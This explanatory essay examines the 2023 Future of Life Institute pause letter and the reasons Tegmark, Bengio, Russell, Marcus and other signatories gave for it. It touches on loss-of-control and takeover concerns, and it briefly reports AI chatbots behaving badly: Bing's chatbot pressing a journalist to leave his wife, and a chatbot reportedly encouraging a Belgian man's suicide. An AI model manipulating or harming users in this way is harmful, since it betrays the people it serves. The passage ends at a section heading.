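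So three years later FLI still presented the letter as a serious request. In that passage it did not claim to have predicted a disaster or to have wanted only a debate. Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, also warned of "a runaway to superintelligence", which sounds much more like a forecast than anything in the letter.

### Did Tegmark expect a pause?

Tegmark's first known statement that he never expected an immediate pause comes from the Semafor interview, on the day the six months ended. The account is therefore retrospective, and it needs support from other sources because someone whose request has failed has an obvious reason to say he always expected it to fail.

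The letter itself gives some support for this. It proposed a government moratorium as a fallback, so FLI had at least considered that companies might refuse. Tegmark's account of the race also gave him good reason to doubt that they would stop. He thought executives could not slow down without outside pressure, and there was hardly any when he recorded the podcast. It would have been odd for him to expect that pressure to build up in time for an immediate pause.

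Brakel was surprised by how much attention the letter got, which also suggests that FLI did not expect Microsoft and Google to obey it. But he spoke in the same week as Tegmark and worked for the same organisation, so his statement is only slight additional evidence.

Tegmark did not mention his doubts in the spring, but this is weak evidence against his later account. People are less likely to sign a petition if its organiser tells them it will fail, so he had a reason to keep any doubts to himself. His silence does mean that nobody can confirm what he expected.

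Tegmark could have hoped for a pause (wanted one and thought it possible), expected one (thought it likely), or asked for one because the request itself would start a debate. These are easy to confuse. Someone who organises a petition for a ceasefire, for example, may badly want the fighting to stop, think that the generals will ignore the petition, and still believe it will make opposition to the war more respectable.

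| Hoped for a pause | Expected a pause | Wanted to start a debate | How well it fits the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Consistent, and fits both the spring statements and the Semafor interview |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent, but Tegmark denied in September that he had expected an immediate pause |
| Yes | No | No | Consistent, but Tegmark asked for a broad conversation in April and called it his key goal in September |
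| No | No | Yes | Possible only if the request was a pretext; conflicts with FLI's "central hope" and with its later calls for a pause |

The first row gives the best explanation. It does not require anyone to have lied, and Tegmark's statements on the podcast and in Time support it. The last row would be a serious accusation, because it would mean that thousands of people signed a request its organisers did not want anyone to grant. But Tegmark was still arguing for a pause in September 2023, when he could easily have said the letter had succeeded and dropped the idea.

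The order of importance did change. In March, FLI's "central hope" was for companies to pause and coordinate, but in September Tegmark said his "key goal" had been the conversation. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since FLI was describing the outcome it most wanted as an organisation, and Tegmark was describing what he himself was trying to do. Still, he ranked the aim that had succeeded above the one that had failed. His September account is probably accurate about what his aims were, but less reliable about how much each of them mattered to him in March.

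Tegmark told Albergotti that he had not expected an "immediate" pause, and later in the interview he predicted that safety standards would "cause there to be a pause" if politicians listened to voters. So he may have thought in March that a pause would come later, after enough argument. That would make the conversation a step towards the pause, as it had been on the podcast.

### Tegmark's timelines

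In the Semafor interview, Tegmark told Albergotti that the latest prediction for the arrival of AGI was 2026, and that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, put superintelligence within a year after that. When Albergotti asked whether he believed it would happen that fast, Tegmark said he was "very humble" about not knowing the date. But he had seen company leaders and leading researchers move their estimates from decades away to "two years from now, one year from now", and he thought it "quite likely that we're very close to it".

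In the spring, Tegmark had already expected rapid progress but mentioned less precise dates. In his April essay, he quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less and did not rule out five. Tegmark wrote that superintelligence was a more short-term issue than climate change or most people's retirement planning. He also cited the Metaculus estimate that superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year.

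The predictions of AGI in one or two years were wrong, at least if AGI means AI that can learn and do most human intellectual tasks, including developing AI, as Tegmark took it to mean in April. Two years from the interview was September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that the best system in that year's Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, could complete only 2.5% of them. FLI also called that year for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would have made little sense if it already existed.

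The 2026 date is harder to judge, partly because Tegmark was vague about what he meant. Earlier in the Semafor interview he had talked about AGI that could master language and common knowledge well enough to fool a human, and said "GPT-4 gave us that". By that description, AGI had already arrived in 2023. On his stricter definition from April, an important test is whether AI can do AI research. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" and that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. A research intern can't replace a research team, and the year is not over, but 2026 looks like a much better guess than one or two years did and may be roughly right.

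These predictions covered only when AGI would arrive. To argue that it could do harm, Tegmark quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect to lose control once machines outsmarted them. Tegmark said that nobody had convincingly refuted this. The chance of losing control to AGI by a given date is the chance that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of losing control by then if it does. If there were a 50% chance of AGI by 2026, and a 10% chance of losing control of it by then if it arrived, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. If the second figure were 80%, the risk would be 40%.

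Tegmark did not give either figure. In April he had written that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more, which would be a good reason for precaution even though it would not make disaster likely. By quoting Turing with approval, he implied a much higher chance that people would lose control once AGI arrived, unless governments acted. Since he also thought AGI was probably very close, this is nearly a forecast of danger within a few years if governments did too little, though he did not tie it to the next model. If AGI arrives later than he thought, that will be evidence against his dates, but we will have learned little about what would happen after it arrives.

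FLI's case for stopping immediately also depended partly on when AGI would arrive. A six-month halt in 2023 would have been much less urgent if AGI were 50 years away, and FLI had assumed it would come early. So Tegmark can reasonably say that the letter didn't predict harm from the next model, but not that he argued for it without a forecast in mind.

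## Why did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell support the letter?

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the two scientists FLI named as advisers on the draft, both said in the spring of 2023 that companies were developing AI faster than governments could regulate it. Neither claimed that the next model was likely to escape human control. Bengio was mainly worried about what people might do with powerful AI, and his fear of humans losing control of it developed mostly after he signed. Russell had worked on the problem of controlling AI for about ten years, but it was a secondary part of his case for a pause.

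### Bengio's explanation at signing

Bengio signed the letter on 29 March 2023, according to Mila, and soon explained why in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. (A machine passes the Turing test if people talking to it can't tell that it is a machine.) He wrote that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". He wanted to alert the public and to give societies time to understand the new systems and write rules for them.

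Bengio thought that ChatGPT had, figuratively speaking, increased commercial competition "tenfold". He thought companies might now rush ahead and drop the habits of transparency and open science they had built up over the previous decade. Less cautious companies would have an advantage over the others. He suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for regulation that "levels the playing field". He made this coordination argument within weeks of the letter's release.

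When Bengio explained why he had signed, he wrote about power. Machines could now pass for people, and someone could use that ability to manipulate politics. More capable tools might also concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries, which he thought would threaten democracy, global security and competitive markets. A six-month pause would not have done much about this by itself. It might have let OpenAI's rivals catch up, but the ones most likely to do so were other rich companies.

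Bengio answered the charge of alarmism by pointing out that the letter "does not claim that GPT-4 will become autonomous" and threaten humanity, a claim he said would be technically wrong. But he said that what malicious or careless people could do with these tools and their successors in the coming years was both very dangerous and likely. That is a forecast of misuse, although a loose one, since he didn't say how much harm would count or which model would make it possible.

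Only one sentence of Bengio's post is about machines that act against human goals. He wrote that nobody could guarantee such systems would not appear in the foreseeable future. He found this risk much harder to predict than disinformation and thought researchers should study both.

He also said he disagreed with much of what the people most worried about human extinction had written about existential risk. He associated their writing with "long-termism", the view that protecting the far future is one of our most important moral duties. His rule was to weigh every risk by its size and probability. He argued that because the distant future is so uncertain, distant risks should not draw attention away from harm to people alive today.

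Bengio did not expect the companies to comply. "Even if the hope is slim, it is worth starting a discussion," he wrote, because society would soon have to make collective choices about AI. He compared the pause to efforts against climate change, where small steps are worth taking even if they don't solve the problem. Six months later, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. Bengio's remarks show that one of the scientists FLI consulted publicly doubted that spring that the laboratories would stop, and still thought the debate made the letter worthwhile. This is useful evidence about Tegmark's claim, though it can't establish what Tegmark himself was thinking in March.

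In most of this post, Bengio complains that companies are racing without oversight, but he was at least as worried about misuse. He also wanted things that FLI had not put in the letter, such as public money for AI in medicine and climate research.

### Bengio's growing fear of losing control

Bengio's emphasis changed within weeks. On 3 May he told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner, who had begun warning that AI might manipulate people. Fortune (2023) quoted Bengio as saying that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious, but that Hinton was the pessimist and he himself was "more on the optimistic side". About two weeks later, seven weeks after he had signed the letter, Fortune (2023) reported his warning to the Financial Times that humans risked losing control of more advanced AI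 within the decade.

Later in 2023, Bengio gave his fullest account of his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had known the argument about controlling AI since 2019, when he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that he understood it intellectually but thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he carried on with his research.

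When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, rather like the signatories Aaronson had accused of mocking GPT. But within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 was then better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought neural networks most lacked. He believed OpenAI had probably achieved this without changing the basic design, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply what was still missing. If that ability was so close, his old estimate of the time to human-level AI was far too long, so he replaced it with 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence.

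He also accepted Hinton's argument that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. People share knowledge slowly, at about 39 bits per second in speech. Computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so large numbers of copies of an AI system can learn in parallel and pool the results.

Bengio's priorities shifted because he changed his estimate of when the danger might arrive, so he could keep his rule for weighing risks. Under that rule, if a danger is a century away, its uncertainty is a good reason to worry more about present harm. Once he thought the danger might be only five years away, he had reason under the same rule to give it far more weight.

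Bengio did not claim to know that disaster was coming. To explain how caution in science differs from caution in decisions, he recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wanted AI researchers to follow Szilard when making decisions, while still avoiding claims they could not support. He was again making the precautionary argument, but about a much larger danger than those he had stressed in the spring.

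By 2024, Bengio was regularly warning about human extinction. Obsolete, a publication whose author interviewed him that year, wrote that he had begun warning the year before that AI could drive humanity extinct. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* reports that at the World Summit AI conference he named extinction and loss of human control as risks of "agentic" AI, which pursues goals by taking actions itself.

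Since then, Bengio has become more hopeful about a technical solution and more worried about how soon we will need one. In January 2026, he said in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of his work at LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Such a system would be designed to understand the world and make honest predictions about it, without goals of its own, and could help to oversee AI agents that do have goals. Not long afterwards, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several dangers had been "only theoretical until this year" but were now supported by evidence.

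By the autumn, Bengio was worried that things could go wrong sooner than he had expected. He told CBS News that his view had changed since the Hugging Face hack and since Anthropic's Mythos model showed what it could do in cyberattacks (*We're racing towards huge dangers*). He wanted to stop the development of more capable systems altogether. In an October essay for Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies and said he no longer expected governments to regulate in time.

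He also wrote in his 2026 essay that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this contradicts his 2023 rule, which would allow a large enough benefit to outweigh a very small risk. Perhaps he meant it as rhetoric. Either way, the essay alone is a poor guide to why he signed the letter.

### Bengio's later accounts of the letter

Bengio has often described how he changed his mind, but he has said much less about the letter itself. When he discussed it in 2023, he mostly kept to his original reasons.

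Bengio's explanation shifted most clearly in an interview that year on The New Yorker Radio Hour. When the host, David Remnick, asked how the letter had come about and what motivated it, Bengio replied that AI could disrupt democracies in the short term and that advances in the coming years could lead to a loss of control, with "potentially even more catastrophic impacts". He again mentioned democracy first, but he spent half of his answer on loss of control, which had filled one sentence of his long earlier blog post. He still agreed with Altman that current systems were unlikely to break free.

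Bengio was more careful in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions*. He linked his decision to sign to the realisation that bad actors could exploit what language models had learned about people and society, and could turn a harmless model into a malicious one at almost no cost. He wrote that he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By this account, he signed before he reached that conclusion, which is consistent with what he wrote in the spring.

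In the paragraph about signing, he cited Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent able to pursue goals on the internet. But in the radio interview, which took place after March, he described Auto-GPT as only weeks or months old, so it may have influenced his thinking soon after he signed more than his decision to sign.

In September 2023, six months after the letter, FLI published a statement in which Bengio approved of the public alarm about "unchecked, unregulated AI development" and asked governments to protect safety and democracy. His position seems to have changed little since April.

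Bengio's later accounts are less reliable about when he became afraid. Goldman reported in January 2026 that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier, with no idea how to fix the problem. But by his own earlier account, he was only beginning to be impressed by ChatGPT in January 2023, and that spring he described himself as "fundamentally optimistic". He may have been more frightened than he admitted in public, and "three years ago" may be only a rough date. But his October 2026 essay again described a faster change than he had in 2023, when he said that his concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring. In the essay, he wrote that ChatGPT's release made him realise how far AI had come and that "at that moment" he felt he had no choice.

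Bengio's 2023 account is more believable because he gave it within months of the events and it includes unflattering details, such as his search for ChatGPT's mistakes. FLI, which published the letter, has since become a funder of his nonprofit, LawZero. That is a reason to treat his recent recollections of the period with a little more care, although they don't make FLI look especially good.

Bengio now dates his fear of losing control of AI to the end of 2022, earlier than he did before, but the recent accounts don't give it as his reason for signing. Other people have made that connection. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety* reproduces the blurb for an interview produced by the Atlantic's marketing studio. According to the blurb, the possible harms of his life's work "weighed so heavily on Bengio" that he signed. This presents the struggle with his conscience that he described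 later in 2023 as his reason for signing, though he gave a quite different explanation when he signed.

### Russell's case in spring 2023

In the week after the letter came out, Russell said in Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* that large language models were intrinsically very hard to understand, and so very hard to make safe. He said they presented real risks, but "not the sort of apocalyptic risks of taking over the world". As an example of the real risks, he cited a man in Belgium who had reportedly killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him.

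Russell's argument was mostly about how these models work. Developers adjust about a trillion numbers until the model predicts the next word well, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it gives a particular answer. To stop it giving dangerous advice, they hire people to rate its answers, which Russell compared to telling a dog that it has been good or bad. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 misbehaved 29% less often than its predecessor, but Russell thought this fell far short of controlling it.

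Russell said "the real reason behind this request for a moratorium" was that developers should take sensible precautions before deploying a system to millions of people. The letter asked for something slightly different, a halt to training. Restricting chatbots that were already on sale would have been a better way to prevent another death like the one in Belgium. Russell's examples strongly support testing before release but only indirectly support a halt to training.

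A few weeks later, Russell took a position closer to the letter's in an interview for the World Economic Forum, which did not air until August. He said technology was moving fast and governments slowly, so developers should pause "the development and release" of more powerful models while regulation caught up. When the interviewer pointed out that nobody had paused, Russell said this was debatable. China had proposed requiring AI systems to produce true information, which some people thought was effectively a ban on language models, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. This answer was generous to the letter, since Russell admitted he didn't know whether it had influenced China and, according to OpenAI, there had been no GPT-5 training run to stop. His answer also suggests that strict rules on what companies could release would have addressed much of his concern.

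He also told Science Friday that the major governments had "arguably" already supported the petition by endorsing the OECD principles. This was less persuasive, because governments can accept those principles without wanting a moratorium.

Russell also discussed losing control of AI, but usually as a future problem. On Science Friday he said that current systems did not present that risk "as far as we know", because they seemed bad at planning. He also said that he now expected dangerously powerful systems sooner than he had a few years before. In April he argued that language models might be forming internal goals that nobody could see, according to Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023). In May he told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether they had such goals.

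Russell told the World Economic Forum that people usually speak and write for a purpose, such as winning an election or an argument, and that a model learning to imitate them might do it better if it acquired similar purposes. He thought this was the natural explanation for a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept urging a New York Times journalist to leave his wife, even after the journalist had changed the subject to buying a rake. He accepted that there were other explanations. One is that the model was simply continuing a strange conversation in the way its training text made most likely, which would not require a lasting goal.

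Russell did not expect GPT-4 to cause a catastrophe. He was "not too concerned at the moment" about it going rogue, and worried more that someone could use a model to write a million pieces of disinformation in a morning, each tailored to one reader. The day before the interview, Yann LeCun had accused people like him of being prophets of doom. "We're not predicting doom," Russell replied. "We're saying we need to work on containment." He said this in the spring of 2023, long before anyone could say that a forecast of doom had failed.

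Russell used "containment" to mean something like the thick building around a nuclear reactor. He said the Chernobyl disaster had cut the number of new nuclear plants each year by a factor of about ten, so companies that wanted their industry to survive should welcome safety rules. This argument works for accidents that people can recover from, but Russell thought they might not be able to recover from one involving systems more powerful than people.

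### Russell's unanswered warning

In his September 2023 anniversary statement for FLI, Russell complained that governments and AI researchers had ignored Alan Turing's 1951 warning about losing control. He compared this to sending an out-of-office reply to an email in which a superior alien civilisation warns humanity that it is coming. He said that after the pause letter, humanity had returned to the office and read the email.

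Here Russell presents the letter as a warning about superhuman AI, whereas in April he had said the "real reason" for a moratorium was to make companies take precautions with systems they were about to release. He already had the broader concern when he signed, since the alien email comes from *Human Compatible*, published four years before the letter. He was also describing what the letter had achieved, which may differ from why he signed it. His comments in a Time profile from the same year confirm that he was thinking about its effect. He said that general-purpose AI now seemed more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe, but he was heartened that governments had become willing to listen.

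In the book, the aliens say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. The comparison therefore assumes that superhuman AI is coming, and Russell complains that people knew this and did nothing to prepare. Like Tegmark in his predictions about AGI, Russell forecasts only its arrival.

Russell's case for the letter was mainly about oversight. Racing played a smaller part in it than in Bengio's, and in the spring Russell said little about companies being trapped by their rivals. He blamed money and the slowness of governments, and liked to quote the biologist Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference, who had concluded that once commercial interests dominate the discussion of a new technology, it is too late to regulate it.

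Russell has since talked more directly about the race. In 2026 he testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to ABC News. He was an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its move away from being a non-profit, and Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour. The testimony served Musk's side, so it is weaker evidence of Russell's own priorities than what he said in 2023.

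## Why did Gary Marcus and other signatories put their names to it?

Marcus signed the letter because he wanted AI experts to speak up together about a technology he considered unreliable and that companies were releasing recklessly. He did not think AGI was close, and he doubted labs would pause. Two MIT students who questioned early signatories that spring heard similar reasons from most of them. A smaller number signed because they feared people would lose control of AI.

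### Marcus's reasons at signing

On the day the letter became public, Marcus announced in his newsletter that he had signed it. He wrote that he had not helped draft it and saw "things to fuss over", such as how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". But he supported its spirit, which he took to be that people should proceed with caution until they had "a better handle on the risks and benefits". This is a mild version of the precautionary argument, which someone can accept without having any view on superintelligence.

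Marcus also promoted the letter on Twitter, where his post drew over 5 million views and complaints on topics ranging from China to Musk's motives. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he replied that critics should judge the letter by its content rather than by who wrote it. He thought Musk's signature mattered less than the fact that people who were not natural allies had signed together. He and Bengio, for example, had argued heatedly in a 2019 public debate.

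This is a good answer to anyone who dismissed the letter because of Musk. But anyone who judged the letter by its text also had to judge passages that Marcus didn't believe. FLI had written about minds that might replace humanity, while he did not think language models were close to AGI. He conceded that concerns about the letter's "hypey-ness" were legitimate, but argued that they didn't weaken the case for reining in systems that companies were already releasing.

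Marcus thought the technology was dangerous partly because it worked badly. He wrote that language models were a very poor basis for getting facts right, but could still "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were deploying them so quickly and widely, with no regulation and little sense of responsibility. In a 5 April interview with Marketplace, *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he compared ChatGPT to a bull in a china shop and complained that companies were trying to connect such systems to everything. An unreliable program does little damage in a laboratory, but it can do a lot more once millions of people get their information from it or a company lets it control a car.

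Marcus had an answer to Aaronson's question about signatories who had mocked GPT. He had criticised language models, but he did not call them an existential danger. Space Daily reported that he told an interviewer later in 2023 that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete".

Marcus's most immediate fear was for the 2024 election. He told Marketplace that it was going to be a "train wreck" because people could now flood the internet with fake news stories that looked authentic. He made a forecast with a date, which FLI had not done in the letter. His prediction is hard to score because he didn't say what would count as a train wreck. It is also a poor test of the letter, because he was talking about tools that people already had.

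### Signing a letter he disagreed with

At the start of April, Marcus published an essay explaining "the real reason" he had signed. He had not thought the moratorium had "any realistic chance of being implemented", but he believed it was time for people to speak up in a coordinated way. Readers were commenting on the essay by 2 April, less than a week after the letter became public. The essay is therefore much better evidence of what Marcus expected when he signed than Tegmark's similar remark, made six months later, is of what Tegmark expected.

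Marcus wrote that his worry, on a scale of 1 to 10, had risen from 6 to 9 in a year, mainly because of "recent observations about people". A year earlier, Google had been holding back its LaMDA chatbot because it was not ready, and he thought Microsoft had learned from Tay, an earlier chatbot that had gone badly wrong. Then ChatGPT became popular, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, boasted about making Google "dance". After the Bing chatbot's strange conversation with a New York Times journalist, Marcus was sure that Microsoft would take the chatbot down. Instead, the company limited the length of conversations and declared the problem solved. He blamed greed more than the trap described in the coordination argument, but he similarly concluded that companies would not slow down by themselves.

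Marcus said he "held [his] nose" over the letter's suggestion that AGI was imminent and over its threshold for the pause. He also saw no obvious way to ensure compliance, and accepted that China might go ahead anyway.

Marcus would have preferred his own proposal. A month earlier, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, had called for a temporary ban on the wide release of AI systems, but not on research. The ban would last until governments set up rules like those for medicines, with phased releases and safety cases, in which a developer has to argue from evidence that its product is safe. His proposal fit his worries far better than FLI's request did, because most of the harm he feared would come from systems already in use. FLI's request was a poor fit for Russell's examples for the same reason.

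About 30 prominent people had signed by the time Marcus saw FLI's text. He could have criticised it or promoted his own plan, but he thought it was more important to build a coalition that included people he often disagreed with, such as Musk and Bengio.

Within days, Marcus judged that the letter had half worked. He thought politicians in Washington had got the message, but "a coalition was not in the cards". Several AI ethics researchers, including those at Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, had attacked the letter. Marcus complained that they could hardly have wanted GPT-5 after criticising the existing models so strongly, yet had missed a chance to oppose it. Emily Bender told Marketplace that she agreed with some of the letter's policy ideas but objected to its "unhinged AI hype". The programme noted that many of the risks she wanted people to focus on were among Marcus's stated reasons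 for signing.

Marcus was right that he and the letter's critics had a lot in common, but he was a little unfair to blame them for the split. FLI had shown people a finished text, so anyone who disliked its account of the danger had to sign anyway, as Marcus did, or refuse. Bender thought the main thing wrong with the letter was the hype that Marcus was willing to overlook.

The novelist David Brin attacked the plan itself in a comment on Marcus's essay. He asked how speaking up together was working any better than 25 years of conferences on ethical AI, and claimed that no moratorium like this had ever worked for a significant time. That claim is too strong, because biologists have held back from human cloning. But he also complained that the proposal had no effective incentives. A public statement does not reduce a company's profit from continuing unless it leads to rules that do.

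### What Marcus has said since

Marcus seems to have agreed that speaking up was not enough. In his September 2023 statement for the Future of Life Institute, he complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He said that no new laws had passed, that no big technology company had committed to being open about its training data, and that nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up. His claim about laws was overstated if China's approval system for chatbots counts as a new law.

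That week, Tegmark was delighted that people were talking. If Marcus had signed only to start a conversation, he should have been pleased too, but he was disappointed. This suggests that in March he had wanted people to speak up mainly because he hoped governments would respond.

Since 2023, Marcus has put much more weight on the possibility that he is wrong about AGI. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that he would bet a lot on language models improving more slowly, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was mistaken was reason to start preparing at once, partly because a global treaty tends to take a decade. This argument has the same form as the earlier example of a pause that is worthwhile at a 2% risk.

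It also lets him campaign for caution while remaining sceptical. Marcus (2025) said in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that simply making models bigger had failed to produce AGI. Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, a list of his articles for the magazine, includes one from April 2026 on why AI would not take people's jobs yet. The following month he co-wrote a piece complaining that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them.

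On 10 June 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote on X that it was "not literally impossible to pause or slow down" and that doing so was a choice. He did not mention the 2023 letter. He strongly believed that if the leading laboratories kept refusing, "it will eventually lead to tremendous harm". This is more of a forecast than what he wrote about the pause in March 2023, but it will be difficult to refute because it has no date. He added that essentially all his warnings of this kind had come true, but he would have to explain how his prediction of a train wreck in 2024 fits that claim.

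### The early signatories

Marcus wrote a lot about his decision, but most signatories published nothing about theirs. Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students, set out to interview some of the less famous ones. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because those people would probably see a message from their own university. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered a written questionnaire to anyone too busy for that. They spoke with 21 signatories and collected written answers from others. The group came from five continents and included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and chief executives.

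Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had not been "expecting or hoping" for one, and did not believe anybody who signed expected it. He thought the letter was the only way to get so much attention from the media and regulators. He also said he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

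Others disagreed with the text even more openly. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but that the main signatories' names could give it public impact. One anonymous signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter.

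Some people liked the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to let everybody "breathe a bit", and Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, said that slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. An anonymous respondent could not think of a time in history when a six-month pause would not have improved how people adopted a technology. Aaronson had asked whether the signatories' reasoning would have justified pausing almost any new technology, and this respondent apparently thought it would.

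The signatories hoped to influence three groups of people:

- *Developers.* Reiner said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to stop. These are both versions of the coordination argument.
- *Regulators.* Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would not make a difference but that regulators would.
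- *The public.* Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed rules "even if the moratorium failed".

Reiner also believed that companies had slowed down since the letter, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

The people in the study mostly worried about harms they could already see or expected soon, including misinformation, fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main fear was human extinction. He argued that people should not develop powerful AI if there is even a 1% chance it will wipe out humanity, and he thought any system more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe to build. He also said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously.

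None of the 21 people Struckman and Kupiec spoke to was strongly confident that a pause was realistic. The students had emailed 143 people, who chose for themselves whether to reply, and 122 never spoke to them. If the 21 had been chosen at random, their answers would be good evidence about the whole group, because there would have been only around a 5% chance of meeting nobody who was strongly confident if about 13% of the group were. But signatories with doubts may have been keener to explain themselves, or those with the strongest doubts may have kept quiet. The study therefore doesn't show what share of early signatories expected a pause, and it is even weaker evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later.

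Most of the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May. By then it was fairly clear that laboratories were not rushing to stop, and critics had been attacking the letter for a month, so signatories had some reason to distance themselves from it. But Marcus had said much the same at the start of April, and Bengio had described the hope of a pause as slim that spring. The study is good evidence that people could sign the letter without expecting a pause, and in Perilli's case without wanting one, because a few clear cases are enough to show this.

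Other signatories had reservations because FLI had asked for too little. Zvi reported that Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed because he considered the letter a step in the right direction, though he didn't think it went far enough. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, did not agree with everything in it either, but called it a good reality check. Ken Holstein is the only signatory known to have asked FLI to remove his name.

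### The famous names in September 2023

When the six months ended, FLI published short statements from well-known signatories and introduced them as reflections on "what needs to happen next". Most of these people therefore described what they wanted governments to do rather than why they had signed.

Jaan Tallinn was the exception, because he said he had wanted to make experts' fears known. He told the Future of Life Institute that the results were "mindblowing", and that people wanted regulation even more than he had realised. He did not say what the experts feared, but in March, according to Zvi, he had explained the letter on the BBC in terms of existential risk. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have wanted to find out how the public would react to that fear. But Tallinn co-founded the institute, so his account adds little independent support to Tegmark's.

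Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, warned in his statement that "the worst actors in our society" would use AI as a weapon, and asked for rules that hold people responsible for the harm their systems do. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved that governments had begun to act, and wanted them to block bad actors and maintain "human mastery" over whatever AI became able to do next. Rachel Bronson ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists had founded because they feared what they had made. She thought AI's creators were now giving a similar warning, and was glad that governments were starting to listen to the public's wish for regulation.

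These three statements are about misuse and oversight, and none of them mentions wanting a pause. But FLI had asked Wozniak, Allen and Bronson to look ahead, so the omission doesn't show that they had never wanted one.

Yuval Noah Harari came closest to predicting disaster. He asked readers to imagine that a fleet of intelligent aliens would reach Earth in a few years, and said that leading AI experts had given humanity this warning in March, except that the aliens were coming from our own laboratories. He wrote that without action to make AI safe, "within a few years we might lose control of our planet". The letter had asked a question about minds that "might eventually" replace us. Harari kept the "might" but added a time limit and described the threat as already on its way, so a reader who knew the letter only from his summary would think it made a much firmer prediction than it did.

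### What the signatories said they wanted

The table sorts signatories by the aims they stressed, and separates their March and April 2023 statements from later ones. It includes Musk, who said in June 2023 that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause but wanted to support it "for the record" (Fortune, 2023).

| Stated aim | Said in March or April 2023 | Said later |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a pause | FLI, Tegmark, Reiner, Mendelsohn | FLI (June 2026) |
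| Start a debate or make concerns public | Marcus, Bengio, Tegmark, Perilli, Baeza-Yates, Kwon | Musk (June 2023), Tegmark and Tallinn (September 2023) |
| Obtain rules | FLI, Marcus, Bengio, Russell, Winfield | Marcus, Aguirre, Wozniak, Allen and Bronson (September 2023) |
| Warn of loss of control | Tallinn, Koppel | Bengio (later in 2023), Russell and Harari (September 2023) |

A person can have several of these aims, and someone missing from the first row may still have wanted a pause. Soares, for example, thought six months was too short. The second and third aims were also hard to separate for many signatories, because they wanted a public debate so that governments would make rules.

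## Does Elon Musk's founding of xAI discredit his signature?

Elon Musk incorporated xAI, a company to build advanced AI, less than three weeks before he signed a letter calling on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems. His signature is therefore poor evidence of how much he wanted a pause, because a pause would have held back OpenAI and done him almost no harm. But the dates don't prove that he signed in order to hurt OpenAI, and he had worried about AI for years before xAI existed. They are even weaker evidence about whether the letter was right.

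### From X.AI to Grok

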